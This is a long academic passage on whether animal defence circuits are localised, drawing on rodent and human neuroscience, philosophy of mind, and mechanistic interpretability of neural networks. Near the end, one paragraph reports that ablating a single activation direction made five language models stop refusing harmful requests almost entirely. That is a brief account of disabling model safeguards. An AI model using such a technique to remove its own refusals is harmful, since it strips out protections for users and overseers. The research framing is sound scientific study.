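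When the researchers activated the marked cells in the hippocampus, activity rose in five of the 15 other regions they examined, including the basolateral amygdala and the periaqueductal gray. The hippocampal cells could therefore have caused freezing just by driving the pathway LeDoux had already mapped, so freezing under stimulation does not show that each region holds its own share of the threat memory. The memory could be spread over many regions even if the route from remembering to freezing is fairly narrow.

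### What scans and large recordings add

Two human imaging studies seem to contradict each other. In one of them, *A shared threat-anticipation circuit is dynamically engaged at different moments*, Cornwell, Didier and colleagues (2025) scanned 220 adults while they waited for a painful shock accompanied by a disturbing picture and sound. In some trials a countdown told them when it would come, and in others the numbers were random. Many researchers had attributed fear of an imminent harm to the central nucleus of the amygdala and anxiety about an uncertain one to the bed nucleus of the stria terminalis. Cornwell and colleagues found the same regions active in both conditions, and the two nuclei behaved alike. Activity stayed high while the timing was uncertain, and rose briefly just before a shock whose timing people knew.

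Bertram, Hoffmann Ayala and colleagues (2023), in *Human threat circuits*, instead found differences between threats. Forty women learned that certain shapes predicted an electric shock, a film of an attacking bear, or a film of a man attacking with a knife. Activity patterns in the amygdala and hypothalamus differed partly between the three, as the researchers had expected from work on rodents. But no area was more active for the bear than for the shock, and some of the differences could reflect how frightening each threat was.

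The two studies can be reconciled because one varied the timing of a single kind of harm, while the other varied the kind of harm. A brain could have partly separate circuits for pain, predators and hostile people, each of which handles both certain and uncertain danger. But a scanner can't separate neighbouring populations of cells, and a difference in a region's activity between conditions doesn't show whether the person would defend herself differently without that region.

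Recording from individual neurons can show where signals related to threat occur, but intervention is needed to tell which of them produce the defence. *Visual Threat Location Impacts Brain‐Wide Visual Adaptation Networks* (2026) reports activity from about 19,000 sites, most of them single neurons, in each of 35 zebrafish larvae as dark shapes loomed at them. Coverage is much poorer in mammals. *Mapping memory at scale*, a 2026 review, points out that even the densest electrodes sample neurons along a few straight lines through the brain. Large recordings tend to find signals related to threat in many places, and some of these may only reflect that the animal is alert or about to move.

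### How lesions and stimulation can mislead

Interventions need careful interpretation too. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulation of the MOS 6502, a chip that ran early home computers and video games and that engineers understand completely. They treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours, then disabled its roughly 3,500 transistors one at a time and checked which games would still start. Nearly half the transistors made no difference, and about as many were necessary for all three games. The rest were necessary for only one or two.

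Each transistor performs part of some elementary step, such as adding two numbers, and one game happened to depend on that step when the others didn't. A researcher who knew nothing about chips might therefore announce the discovery of Donkey Kong transistors. The transistors met the test of separability on the three games but were not dedicated to any of them. With a hundred games, most of that apparent specificity would probably have disappeared.

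SF1 neurons similarly looked specific to predators when researchers tested a few threats with a mild intervention, and less specific when Kunwar and colleagues used a stronger intervention and more tests. Most of those tests were still of defence. Any claim that a part is dedicated to defence therefore depends on how many other functions the experimenters checked.

But the analogy has limits. Designers made the chip to run any program, and a game is a set of instructions that the chip reads from outside. Natural selection acted on animals that had to escape, feed and mate, which would have given some advantage to keeping the machinery for these functions separate. The best animal evidence also goes beyond lesions. Forcing one transistor on would not start Donkey Kong, whereas forcing the SF1 neurons on produces freezing, running, stress hormones and avoidance, in an order that makes sense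 for a mouse facing growing danger. Jonas and Kording's result is a serious objection to inferring function from loss alone, but a much weaker one when the evidence from loss, activation and natural activity agrees.

A lesion with no apparent effect can also mislead. Suppose that a mouse has two independent routes for escaping a shadow, and each works 90 per cent of the time. With both intact the mouse escapes 99 per cent of the time, and with one destroyed it escapes 90 per cent of the time. An experimenter comparing ten lesioned mice with ten intact ones would expect about nine escapes in the first group and ten in the second, and would probably conclude that the missing route did nothing. Kunwar and colleagues compared groups of nine or ten mice in their test of the response to a shadow. They say that redundancy could explain why killing the SF1 neurons had no effect on this response,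 although the separate routes from the colliculus make it just as plausible that the neurons play no part in it.

After permanent damage, the brain has time to compensate, which can hide what the lost part used to do. Sudden silencing leaves no time for this, but it can disturb regions that normally receive signals from the silenced part. For example, inactivating the amygdala in macaques made distant cortical areas less coordinated. Either compensation or disturbance could make a distributed mechanism look local or a local one look distributed.

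Activation has a simpler weakness. It can show that some cells start a response when the rest of the brain is working, but not that those cells contain the mechanism for it. In Roy's experiment, activating cells in any of nine regions started freezing, perhaps because all nine stored the memory, or perhaps because they all had connections to the few regions needed for freezing. Researchers could find out by activating the cells in one region while silencing another. Kunwar and colleagues considered combining activation of the SF1 neurons with lesions of the amygdala, but thought the surgery too invasive for such a small brain.

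### Which senses of "locatable" the mammalian system meets

The mammalian defence system spans more than one place, but some of its stages are compact. In the hypothalamus, an experimenter can influence much of a mouse's defences from an area smaller than a grain of rice.

Defence circuits are partly dedicated to defence. Some cells in the hypothalamus seem to contribute much more to defence than to any other function researchers have tested, but the regions that detect threats and select actions also serve feeding, orienting and ordinary movement. Closer study has sometimes found specialised cells within a shared region and sometimes found that apparently specialised cells had a broader role, and nobody yet knows which is typical.

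Separability has the best support. Experimenters can weaken a mouse's defence against a rat while sparing its defence against a shadow, or shift it from escape to freezing. But none of these interventions abolished every defensive response and left the rest of the animal's behaviour alone, and no small lesion is likely to, because defence has so many routes. This fits LeDoux's view that there are several defence circuits, but mice don't meet the requirement that there be a single one.

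The least settled question is whether a few variables could describe the whole system. The activity of the SF1 neurons predicts much about how a mouse responds, but the mouse's reaction to a shadow doesn't depend on them, and its heart rate depends on slower changes as well. Each main kind of threat may have its own variable, with some interaction between the variables, or there may be a common state that researchers have not yet isolated.

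## Whether defensive behaviour is enough without a shared internal state

A mouse uses partly different brain pathways to escape from a diving bird and from a cat, and nobody knows whether the two pathways act on a common state. On the dispositional view this doesn't matter, because the mouse reliably detects both threats and protects itself.

### Twelve links or seven

Suppose a creature freezes, stops eating and releases stress hormones in response to each of four threats: a looming shadow, the smell of a cat, an alarm call, and a tone that once came with a shock. Linking every threat directly to every response takes 4 × 3 = 12 links. Linking the four threats to one internal state, and that state to the three responses, takes 4 + 3 = 7. For m threats and n responses, the totals are mn and m + n, so ten threats and five responses would need 50 direct links but only 15 links through a shared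 state.

An observer who presents the four threats and records the responses can't tell the two creatures apart, provided that the links have suitable strengths. Let wᵢⱼ be how strongly threat i produces response j. In the direct design, all twelve strengths can vary independently. In the shared design, threat i raises the state by aᵢ and the state drives response j with strength bⱼ, so

wᵢⱼ = aᵢbⱼ.

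In the shared design, if the cat's smell produces twice as much freezing as the alarm call, it must also produce twice as much of the other two responses. The direct design can therefore produce any pattern of responses that the shared design can, but not the other way round. A creature that mostly froze at shadows and mostly stopped eating at smells would need more than one shared state. Thresholds relax this rule a little, because one quantity can produce different responses at different levels, as the activity of SF1 neurons does in mice. But two threats that bring the state to the same level must still produce the same responses.

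Now suppose the strengths do fit the pattern, and the designer adds a fifth threat, the smell of a stoat. The direct design needs three new links, but the shared design needs only one, from the smell to the state, to produce all three responses. An experimenter could look for this difference in the creature's behaviour by pairing the smell with a shock when the creature has no food, then offering food later. If the smell stopped it eating, the smell would probably be acting through something that already controlled eating. Training with food present wouldn't be enough, because the shock itself sets off all three responses and a directly wired creature might learn three links at once.

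A state can also outlast the threat that caused it. Suppose the state halves every minute, a faint threat raises it by 0.6, and the creature freezes when it reaches 0.8. A faint smell alone has no visible effect. But if a faint alarm call follows a minute later, the state rises to 0.3 + 0.6 = 0.9 and the creature freezes. A directly wired creature could do the same only if each response had its own memory of recent threats, and the three memories would have to fade at the same rate to keep the responses in step. In mice, the effects of stimulating SF1 neurons with light continued after the light went off, which suggests a lasting state of this kind.

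The two designs differ most clearly when an experimenter changes something inside the creature. The strengths can be put in a table, with a row for each threat and a column for each response. In the direct design, cutting a link empties one cell. In the shared design, cutting a link into the state empties a row, cutting a link out of it empties a column, and halving the state halves every number in the table. To halve every number in the direct design, the experimenter would have to halve the strength of all twelve links.

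### Miller's argument about thirst

The psychologist Neal Miller made this kind of argument in 1959, with thirst as his example. Researchers can make a rat thirsty by withholding water, feeding it dry food or injecting it with salt solution. They can measure its thirst by how much it drinks, how often it presses a bar for water, or how much bitter quinine they must add to the water before it stops drinking. Linking each cause directly to each measure takes nine relations, but six are enough if all three causes affect thirst and thirst affects all three measures.

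Psychologists already thought of drives in roughly this way. *Eating and drinking as a function of maintenance schedule* describes a drive such as hunger as an intervening variable, defined partly by how researchers establish it, such as by depriving an animal of food for a stated number of hours, and partly by the behaviour they then measure. Miller argued that such a variable is useful when it reduces the number of links between causes and measures. With one cause and one measure, it replaces one link with two. With two of each, there are four links either way. The saving begins with three causes and two measures, where it replaces six links with five.

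Explaining several behaviours by a single internal state, such as thirst, is simpler only if the measures of that state agree. If salt made rats drink more but press a bar for water less, "thirst" would be a misleading name for two different things. Miller had already warned that the amount an animal eats is, by itself, a poor measure of its hunger.

According to the Society for Neuroscience's obituary *Neal Elgar Miller*, Miller showed that animals can acquire fear and that it can then act as a drive, and he later turned to hunger and thirst. The National Academy of Sciences' *Neal Miller* (2024) describes an experiment from his 1935 doctoral thesis. People learned that the letter T predicted a shock and the number 4 did not. The electrical conductivity of their skin then changed when they saw the T, and also when they merely thought of it. The thought was in effect a new cue, which produced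 the learned response without ever having been paired with a shock. But Miller measured only one response, so the result doesn't show that the cue acted through a state that controlled several responses.

### The same argument about chimpanzees

Animal psychologists later applied Miller's argument to whether chimpanzees understand what others see, want or know. In 1996 Andrew Whiten suggested that an animal reads minds if it treats another's mental state as an intervening variable. A chimpanzee might notice that a rival is facing some food, or watched someone hide it, and expect the rival to grab the food, guard it or come back for it. The thought "he knows about the food" could connect each of these observations with each of these expectations. This variable is part of one animal's understanding of another, whereas the thirst in Miller's argument was a state of the rat itself, but both reduce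 the number of links needed in the same way.

In experiments by Brian Hare, Josep Call and Michael Tomasello, low-ranking chimpanzees avoided food that a dominant chimpanzee could see and went for food that the dominant hadn't seen. Povinelli and Vonk (2003), in *Chimpanzee minds*, replied that chimpanzees certainly form concepts of how others tend to behave, but that adding mental states makes the explanation neither more powerful nor more economical. One contribution to the *Symposium on Butterfill and Apperly* raises a similar problem about a particular intervening variable. If an animal has to work out another's state from observable cues, it might make its predictions from combinations of those cues without ever representing the state.

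In *Black box inference* (1998), the philosopher Elliott Sober proposed a procedure for testing models with an intervening variable against models without one. *Snipping or Editing?* (Andrews, 2016) discusses an experiment Sober later suggested, which combines two earlier tasks. When stealing food from a human competitor, chimpanzees mostly chose an opaque tunnel over a transparent one in the first task, and a quiet trapdoor over a noisy one in the second. An animal might learn a separate rule for each task, but if it is thinking about what the competitor will notice, success in one task should make success in the other more likely.

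Suppose 70 per cent of chimpanzees choose the opaque tunnel and 70 per cent choose the quiet trapdoor. If the choices are unrelated, about 49 per cent will make both, and a much higher figure would suggest a common cause. Every animal faces the same situation, so the correlation can't arise merely because some met a stronger stimulus. The correlation still isn't conclusive, since some chimpanzees might be more alert than others that day.

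Andrews doubts that the experiment could show mindreading in particular. An animal could connect the two tasks with a concept such as detection, which needn't involve minds, since even litmus paper detects acid. High correlations would then show that the chimpanzees had some unifying variable, but not that it represented a mental state. She notes that some researchers accept a unifying variable as enough. In 2007 even the sceptics Derek Penn and Daniel Povinelli granted that an animal would be postulating such a variable if it treated behaviours that looked different but were produced by the same mental state as instances of one abstract kind.

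This problem is less serious for survival circuits, because a shared defensive state doesn't have to represent anyone's mind or feel like anything. But it does have to concern threats. General arousal could also link many cues to many responses, and it rises when an animal meets a mate. An experimenter who finds a common state should check whether food and mates also raise it and, if so, whether it still produces defensive behaviour.

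It is tempting to prefer the seven-link design simply because it is simpler. *Cognitive Simplicity as an Idealisation* argues that simplicity helps researchers think of hypotheses about animal behaviour but shouldn't decide between them. There is one sense in which a smaller number of links does count as evidence. A model with more adjustable numbers can fit accidental features of the data, so its predictions for new data are often worse. Akaike's criterion, a standard way of allowing for this, gives each model the score

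AIC = 2k − 2 ln L,

where k is the number of adjustable quantities, L is the probability that the best-fitting version of the model gives to the data, and lower scores are better. The direct design has 12 adjustable strengths. The shared design has 4 + 3 − 1 = 6, because doubling every aᵢ and halving every bⱼ changes nothing. The direct design therefore wins only if ln L is more than 6 higher, which means making the observations over 400 times as probable. With enough data a real departure from the shared pattern would easily achieve that, so this preference for the simpler model can be overturned.

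### A mouse that looks everything up

In *Thoughts about Thoughts*, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett writes that any claim that an animal acted on a thought is "threatened from below" by the possibility that the animal was only following a drill. Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* describes an extreme case of this, an imagined machine that converses by typing for up to an hour. Its programmers have listed every possible conversation of that length in which what one party says is sensible. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. When the person replies, it searches for conversations that begin with all three lines so far, and it repeats this process for each later reply.

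The machine would answer sensibly whatever anyone typed. But Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster", and that all the intelligence in its replies belongs to its programmers. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it. His argument rules out only the machine's way of producing the behaviour, and doesn't require every intelligent being to work as we do. If we met Martians who talked, traded and made films as well as we do, it would be chauvinistic to call them stupid because their minds processed information differently.

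Block also extended the example to a robot. An intelligent creature could have senses that register only a limited number of different inputs, as a film camera records a limited number of pictures. Its lifetime would then have a limited number of possible histories, and programmers could in principle list a response to each.

The defensive counterpart would be a robot mouse with a complete list of sensory histories and what a real mouse would do after each one. Unlike the creature we imagined earlier, which had memorised a thousand test situations and was helpless in the next one, this mouse always has the right response, so it satisfies the dispositional criterion for any range of threats and conditions.

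The mouse also passes the external tests for a shared state. It responds to a fifth threat in all three ways because the list already contains those responses. It stays wary after a hawk has gone because the entries for that period specify wary behaviour. But nothing inside the mouse is common to its defensive responses. An experimenter who rewrote one entry would change only what the mouse does after one particular history. She could make it less defensive in general by rewriting millions of entries one by one, but there is no single quantity she could halve to do so.

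David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson argue in *Four Challenges to Functionalism* that the problem with look-up machines is that their earlier states don't help to cause the content of later ones, as a thinker's earlier thoughts do. Every entry exists from the start, and the past determines only which entry is active. Seeing a hawk puts a real mouse in a condition that changes how it will respond to whatever comes next, whereas in the look-up mouse it only moves the search to a different part of the list.

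The robot's lack of intelligence may be more obvious than its lack of a survival circuit. Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson point out that with some things only the job matters. Anything that turns small inputs into correspondingly bigger outputs is an amplifier, however it does so. The same seems true of defence in the sense of what LeDoux calls survival functions, which even a bacterium performs. The look-up mouse performs one when it protects itself. But LeDoux also requires a circuit to compute whether something is a threat, and the look-up mouse has an entry for a hawk and an entry for a cloud without ever sorting threats from other things.

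Block argues that his machine is unintelligent because it does so little with its input, and that it would be just as unintelligent if its list had appeared by accident. A newborn mouse's reflexes are also fixed in advance by natural selection, but that alone doesn't make them like the machine, because innate reflexes can involve a good deal of processing.

### What a richer behavioural profile can exclude

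Dispositionalists can reply that requiring the right behaviour in enough untested cases excludes look-up machines, because nobody could build one that passed. If a mouse's senses supplied only ten yes-or-no signals each second, a single minute would have 2⁶⁰⁰, or about 10¹⁸⁰, possible histories, far more than there are particles in the universe. Block gives a similar estimate of 10¹⁵⁰⁰ for his hour of conversation, but replies that the size doesn't matter because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is, and an example that is possible only in principle can refute such a claim.

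The reply works better as a claim about evidence. Any real creature that defends itself across a huge range of situations must use regularities among them, because it has no room to store a separate response for each one. A biologist who studies real animals can therefore ignore look-up mice. But the size argument does not exclude the directly wired creature, which needs only twelve links and whose behaviour in response to the four threats is perfectly regular.

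A dispositionalist could exclude that creature by including learning and persistence in the profile. The profile might require that a new threat quickly comes to trigger all the responses, and that one faint threat makes the creature more sensitive to another. Both requirements concern behaviour, so the dispositional view can use them. A creature with only simple direct links would not meet them. A designer could solve this by adding a rule that copies each newly learned link to the other two responses, and by keeping the memories synchronised. The creature would then behave as if it had a shared state, but it would in effect also have gained parts that coordinate its responses, as the intermediate view requires. A sufficiently rich profile therefore excludes uncoordinated reflexes in any creature of physically possible size, but it doesn't show that the coordination takes the form of a single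 state.

*Behaviorism and psychologism*, by the philosopher Hanoch Ben-Yami, goes further and argues that what matters in Block's example is the machine's linguistic behaviour, not the processes behind it. On this approach, the look-up mouse should at some point behave differently from a real mouse, most obviously when its list runs out. A machine prepared for an hour's conversation has no replies for the second hour. Block answers that people die too, and that programmers could make the list long enough to match a normal lifespan. For almost any mouse, a list covering ten years would be long enough.

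The remaining difference between the look-up mouse and a real one is how they respond to internal changes. Dispositionalists could add such changes to the conditions in their criterion, for example by asking what the mouse would do if a drug halved some internal quantity. But the criterion would then concern the mouse's parts as well as its behaviour. Block makes the same objection to a proposal he credits to Daniel Dennett, which counts sensible answers as intelligent only if the machine finds them without an explosive search. That requirement also concerns how the machine works inside.

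Paralysis creates the opposite problem. A rat paralysed with curare can't freeze or run, though the tone may affect its brain much as before. We could say that it still has the capacity for defence and would use it if its muscles worked. Block allows behaviourists to say this, since they can describe the missing condition, working muscles, in physiological terms. The concession is small, but it means that even the simplest description of the rat's defensive abilities refers to something inside the rat.

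### What the criterion is for

How much these exceptions matter depends on why we want to know whether something has a survival circuit. If we only want to predict whether a mouse will run from a cat, a well-tested disposition is enough. If we want to calm the mouse, it matters a great deal whether one state or twelve links drive its responses, because a drug that lowers that state would reduce every response. If we want the criterion to help us decide whether an animal could feel fear, how much the exceptions matter depends on what a feeling is.

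LeDoux and Brown hold that a feeling arises when the brain represents its own lower-level information. Networks in the prefrontal, parietal and insular cortex first unconsciously combine a perceived threat with memories. The person becomes conscious of the danger when the same networks form a further representation of that combination. For the experience to be fear, it must include the self, as an awareness that I am in danger. It also draws on a "fear schema", which is knowledge about harmful things and how people react to them. Survival circuits contribute arousal and bodily responses, which alter processing in the cortex.

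On this theory, a defensive survival circuit is neither necessary nor sufficient for fear. LeDoux and Brown predict that damage to the circuit should weaken fear without eliminating it. Other survival circuits can contribute to fear, as when someone is afraid of starving or freezing to death. Dread of death or of a meaningless life may involve no survival circuit. An animal could also have an active defence circuit and feel nothing.

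So whether a creature has twelve links or seven should make little difference to whether it can be afraid. Suppose that a person's defensive responses ran through separate links, and that the rest of her brain were normal. She could still recognise a snake, know that it might bite her, and notice that she was freezing and that her heart was racing. According to LeDoux and Brown, noticing such responses can activate the fear schema. She would still feel fear, though it might be weaker or different without whatever a shared state normally adds. On this theory, the look-up mouse would feel nothing, because it has no networks that represent its own states, and neither would a simple creature that had a shared state but no such networks.

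Scarantino also accepts a higher-order theory, but for him the underlying state, basic fear, is a motivational state that can drive behaviour with no feeling at all. It becomes conscious when a higher-order state represents that one is having it. He leaves open whether the creature must actually form that representation or need only be disposed to. But the motivational state is itself one of the two parts of conscious basic fear on his account, so it seems that the state must be occurring for the feeling to represent it correctly.

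A disposition alone doesn't supply a shared internal state. A sleeping rat is disposed to flee from cats, but it isn't in a state of fear. In a creature with a shared state, the threat turns the disposition into an active condition that drives the responses. When the directly wired creature meets a cat, several processes start at once with no single condition causing them, only what Scarantino would call an emergent variable. If a brain like ours represented this as "I am afraid", it would be representing a cause that didn't exist.

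The two theories treat that mistake differently. LeDoux and Brown think a conscious experience can occur without the lower-level state it seems to be about. They cite a rare form of Charles Bonnet syndrome, in which people with severe damage to the visual cortex have vivid visual hallucinations. On their view, the person with separate links would really feel afraid. On Scarantino's account, she couldn't have conscious basic fear, because she has no basic fear to be conscious of. She might still have some other feeling of fear, since he says his theory covers only one kind.

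## What it means to locate a mechanism in a trained network

In the creature with twelve links, each link is a separate part that an experimenter could cut. Training rarely gives an artificial neural network such separable parts. Even with full access to a network, an experimenter can fail to find the part that does a particular job, because there may not be one. Philosophers argued about what follows from this long before modern language models existed. Their example was belief, but the argument applies equally to defence.

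### Sixteen facts in one small network

Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, trained a small network to judge 16 statements about animals, such as "Dogs have fur" and "Fish have legs". The network took each statement as a string of ones and zeros, passed it through four hidden neurons (neurons between the input and the output) and produced a number close to 1 for true and close to 0 for false. It also judged some new statements correctly, accepting "Cats have legs" and rejecting "Cats have scales".

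Ramsey and colleagues trained a network on a set of statements. It is hard to say where the network keeps the information that dogs have fur, because each answer depends on many connections and each connection contributes to many answers. They then trained a second network on the same statements plus one more, "Fish have eggs". The connections in the two networks differed throughout, whereas two databases that differed by one fact would differ by one entry.

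We ordinarily think of beliefs as separate items. Someone can wake from a nap having forgotten that the car keys are in the refrigerator, and have forgotten nothing else. One belief can also lead to a conclusion while another plays no part. A detective might infer that the butler is lying because he knows that the village hotel is closed, or because he knows that the morning train no longer runs, and there is a fact about which belief he used. Ramsey and colleagues argued that it makes no sense to ask which stored proposition their networks used to reach an answer. They concluded that if human memory works in the same way, there are no beliefs as we ordinarily conceive of them.

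The same reasoning would apply to a network that learned to flee from 16 dangers. If its responses to snakes and falling rocks used exactly the same connections, it would have no dedicated pathway for either, and nobody could tell which defence it was using at a given time.

Ramsey and colleagues considered a dispositional reply that identifies a belief with the network's disposition to produce a certain pattern of activation. They objected that these dispositions are inseparable, so one cannot be active while another is idle. Someone who holds the dispositional view of survival circuits can accept this, because they do not claim that the dispositions are separate causes. Ramsey and colleagues also conceded that a network might contain a hidden code with a discrete state for each statement, and that finding such a code would seriously undermine their argument.

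Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, replied that a state can be a cause without having its own part of the system. Ramsey and colleagues needed a further argument to show that scattered representations play no causal role, and they did not give one. Egan compared beliefs with the gene for sickle-cell anaemia. Geneticists treat it as a distinct cause of the disease, although its complex chemical structure probably has no special significance in biochemistry. So something can be discrete in one description but not in a finer one. She also cited Forster and Saidel's very simple network, in which one can add or delete a single representation even though it is spread over the network.

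Egan doesn't think behaviour is enough for belief, either. She imagines a robot that behaves exactly like a person because Martian scientists move its limbs and speech organs by remote control. It has no beliefs, because its own internal states don't produce its behaviour. Her position matches the intermediate view of survival circuits, which requires internal causes but doesn't require each one to be in a single place. Her reply is convincing, but it doesn't include a method for finding a scattered cause experimentally.

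### One direction through a hundred neurons

Suppose a layer of a network has 100 neurons, and a threat of strength t raises the activation of each by t/10. A later part of the network computes the threat's strength by multiplying each activation by 1/10 and adding up the results. Each neuron contributes t/100, so the total is t. Silencing one neuron lowers this total by 1 per cent. An experimenter who silenced the neurons one at a time would see little effect from each, and might conclude that the network had no threat signal.

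But we can also treat the 100 activations as a single point, h, in a space of 100 dimensions. A threat moves this point along one direction, w, whose entries are all 1/10. The reading is the product w·h. An experimenter can remove the direction by changing the activations to

h′ = h − (w·h)w.

Since w·w = 100 × 1/100 = 1, the new reading is w·h′ = w·h − w·h = 0. The edit removes the whole threat signal without silencing any neuron, and it changes each activation by only t/10.

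Now suppose that the same neurons also carry a food signal of strength f, which raises 50 of them by f/10 and lowers the other 50 by f/10. When the later part reads the threat, the two halves of the food signal cancel, and removing the threat direction leaves the food signal unchanged. The threat direction is therefore dedicated to threat, even though every neuron carries both signals. The threat signal is still not confined to a few neurons, but it can be separated by intervention and described by one variable.

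The rest of the network responds to directions in a layer's activity, because neurons in the next layer work with weighted sums of that activity. An experimenter can subtract a direction while the network is running. Doing the same in a brain would mean adjusting many neurons at once, each by the right amount.

A layer of 512 neurons has room for only 512 directions at right angles to one another. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) describes the hypothesis of superposition, that a layer can represent more features than it has neurons by using directions that are almost at right angles. In a layer of this size, two directions chosen at random typically overlap by about 1/√512, or 0.04. Reading one of them therefore picks up about 4 per cent of the other's signal, which causes little error if only a few features are active at once. Because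 of this overlap, removing the direction that represents threat would slightly disturb other features, so that direction would be only approximately dedicated to threat.

*A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (Rabiza, 2024) discusses how researchers at Anthropic redescribed a layer of 512 neurons as more than 4,000 features. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild each pattern of activation by combining a few features from a large set. Some features responded to DNA sequences, others to legal language or Hebrew text. A human evaluator who didn't know which were features and which were neurons found the features much easier to interpret.

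Whether a signal counts as localized therefore depends on the units researchers use to describe the network. According to *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026), "feature" can mean a neuron, a direction, an item in an autoencoder's list or a component of a network circuit, because researchers disagree about the right level of analysis. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) points out that researchers have to choose a unit before they start, and that studying single neurons will reveal little if the information lies along other directions. The hidden code that Ramsey and colleagues thought possible could lie along such directions, and inspecting the connections one by one would not reveal it.

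### Swapping activations between two inputs

Silencing a part shows whether a network needs it, but not what the part contributes. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, gave a small language model two-option questions about capital cities. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27 per cent, while doing the same to 12 random neurons made almost no difference. But when Yavuz replaced the activations of the selected neurons with those from questions about other capitals, the answers hardly changed. Each neuron's activation was nearly the same for every question. The model depended on these neurons, much as a rat's freezing depends on oxygen, but they seemed to carry no information about any particular capital.

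An interchange intervention is a better test of what a part contributes. Suppose a network outputs "flee" for a picture of a snake and "stay" for a picture of a rabbit. The experimenter runs it on the snake and records the activations of a chosen set of parts. She then runs it on the rabbit and replaces those parts' activations with the recorded ones. If the output changes to "flee", the parts carry information that distinguishes the snake from the rabbit and determines the response.

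Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, note that swapping uses only values that arise from actual inputs, whereas silencing may force a part into a state it never normally enters. The combination of values can still be unusual, because some come from the snake picture and the rest from the rabbit picture. One swap also doesn't show that the parts carry information about danger. They might carry information about the snake's shape or colour, so an experimenter needs many pairs in which one picture shows something dangerous and the other doesn't, and the pairs should otherwise have little in common.

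### Equal accuracy with different parts

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, used interchange interventions to find out how many parts networks need to carry one variable. They trained 30 recurrent networks, each with six hidden units, to report whether the number of ones so far in a sequence was odd or even. Recurrent networks read a sequence one item at a time and keep a running internal state. All 30 networks reached 100 per cent accuracy.

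In each test, He and colleagues had a network read two short sequences separately. They took its internal state after one sequence, the base, and overwrote some of the units with their values from the other, the donor. The network then read a few more digits. For example, the base might be 110, the donor 100 and the extra digits 010. The base and extra digits together contain three ones, but the donor and extra digits contain two, so if the overwritten units carry the count, the network should answer "even". The researchers tried every set of units on all 512 combinations of sequences and looked for the smallest set that produced the donor's answer more than 90 per cent of the time. Ten networks needed two units, nineteen needed three and one needed four.

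They found similar differences in language models. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a model should continue with "Mary". The donor text repeated the other name, so its correct answer was "John". The researchers swapped the outputs of attention heads at the last word, using 2,048 pairs of texts. The smallest sufficient set had three heads in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model with 144 attention heads. It had two heads in each of five models with the same architecture, which other researchers had trained from different random starting points. All six models were at least 98.9 per cent accurate.

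In each of these networks, researchers can locate a small set of parts that carries the variable, but they can't infer the size of that set from how well the network performs. Two animals might likewise defend themselves equally well using different numbers of parts, even if their brains developed from the same plan.

The exact counts deserve less weight because they depend on the threshold the researchers chose. At 95 per cent instead of 90, models that differ only in their random starting point need either two heads or three. In one of them, the number went from two to three and back during the second half of training, while accuracy stayed at 97.3 per cent or higher. A small change in how well the best pair works can therefore look like a change in the size of the mechanism. The swap at the last word also shows only where the model carries the answer at that point, not all the earlier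 parts that worked it out.

He and colleagues applied the same approach to five larger language models that usually refused harmful requests. They found candidate directions by comparing the models' average activations on harmful and harmless instructions. The models originally refused 65 to 91 per cent of harmful requests, but at most 1.4 per cent after one such direction was removed. Adding one made them refuse at least 94.5 per cent of harmless requests. The result shows that one direction can control a whole class of behaviour in a real model, although refusing a request isn't self-defence.

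They also built two networks of four units whose outputs follow exactly the same probabilities when the experimenter sets the input and reads the output two steps later. In one network, every unit reads the other three, so the input reaches the output through all the other units. The other is a chain in which each unit copies the one before it, so the input travels along a single path. No number of tests at that delay could tell the networks apart, but recording one internal unit gives odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the right network after about 17 trials.

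Here one network produces the behaviour through a single path, and the other produces the same behaviour through a mechanism spread over all its units. Unlike the look-up mouse, both are small enough to build. They match only at that one delay, though, so a defender of the dispositional view can say that they have different dispositions at other delays. But He and colleagues prove that, for any delay an experimenter chooses, every recurrent network has a twin without loops that matches its inputs and outputs at that delay. A behavioural test that measures only one delay can therefore always miss the difference between a recurrent network and its twin.

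### Several sets of parts that each suffice

More than one circuit may explain the same behaviour, though people who look for "the" circuit assume that there is only one. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier work in which Méloux and colleagues listed every candidate explanation of some very small networks. Several different circuits, and several interpretations of them, met the usual standards at the same time.

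Makou and colleagues then looked for the same problem in five Pythia language models. The models had to copy a sequence, for example by continuing "A B C D … A B C" with "D". A search program repeatedly removed the connections that mattered least until only a small circuit remained. The researchers ran it three times for each condition, with common words, rare words and words in between, and obtained 75 circuits. The circuits for rare words looked different from those for common words, but connections found with one kind of word also helped with the others. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99 per cent of their performance. Even repeated searches with the same kind of words produced different circuits.

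The researchers also trained small networks to use two separate rules and confirmed that their methods could detect a real difference in mechanism. They compare the interchangeable circuits with degeneracy in biology. The comparison needs care because an intact network runs all its connections every time, and only the search program's selection of connections varied. This variation is weaker than the kind Barrett and Finlay suggest, in which a mouse might use different neurons to flee on different days.

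Yavuz found a closer parallel to two separate routes. In one test, a model had to identify the main character of *The Lion King*, Simba, before it could give the correct answer, Scar. When Yavuz copied in the activations of 12 neurons from the simpler question "Who is the main character?", the model answered "Simba". Yavuz then tried all 4,096 subsets of these neurons in three models. The smallest subset that changed the preferred answer had four, seven or eight neurons, depending on the model. Among the questions where the full group changed the answer, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change it in 3 of 10 cases for one model, 7 of 10 for another and 7 of 8 for the third. This was more common when the model was less sure of its answer, though Yavuz chose the cutoff between more and less sure after seeing some of the results.

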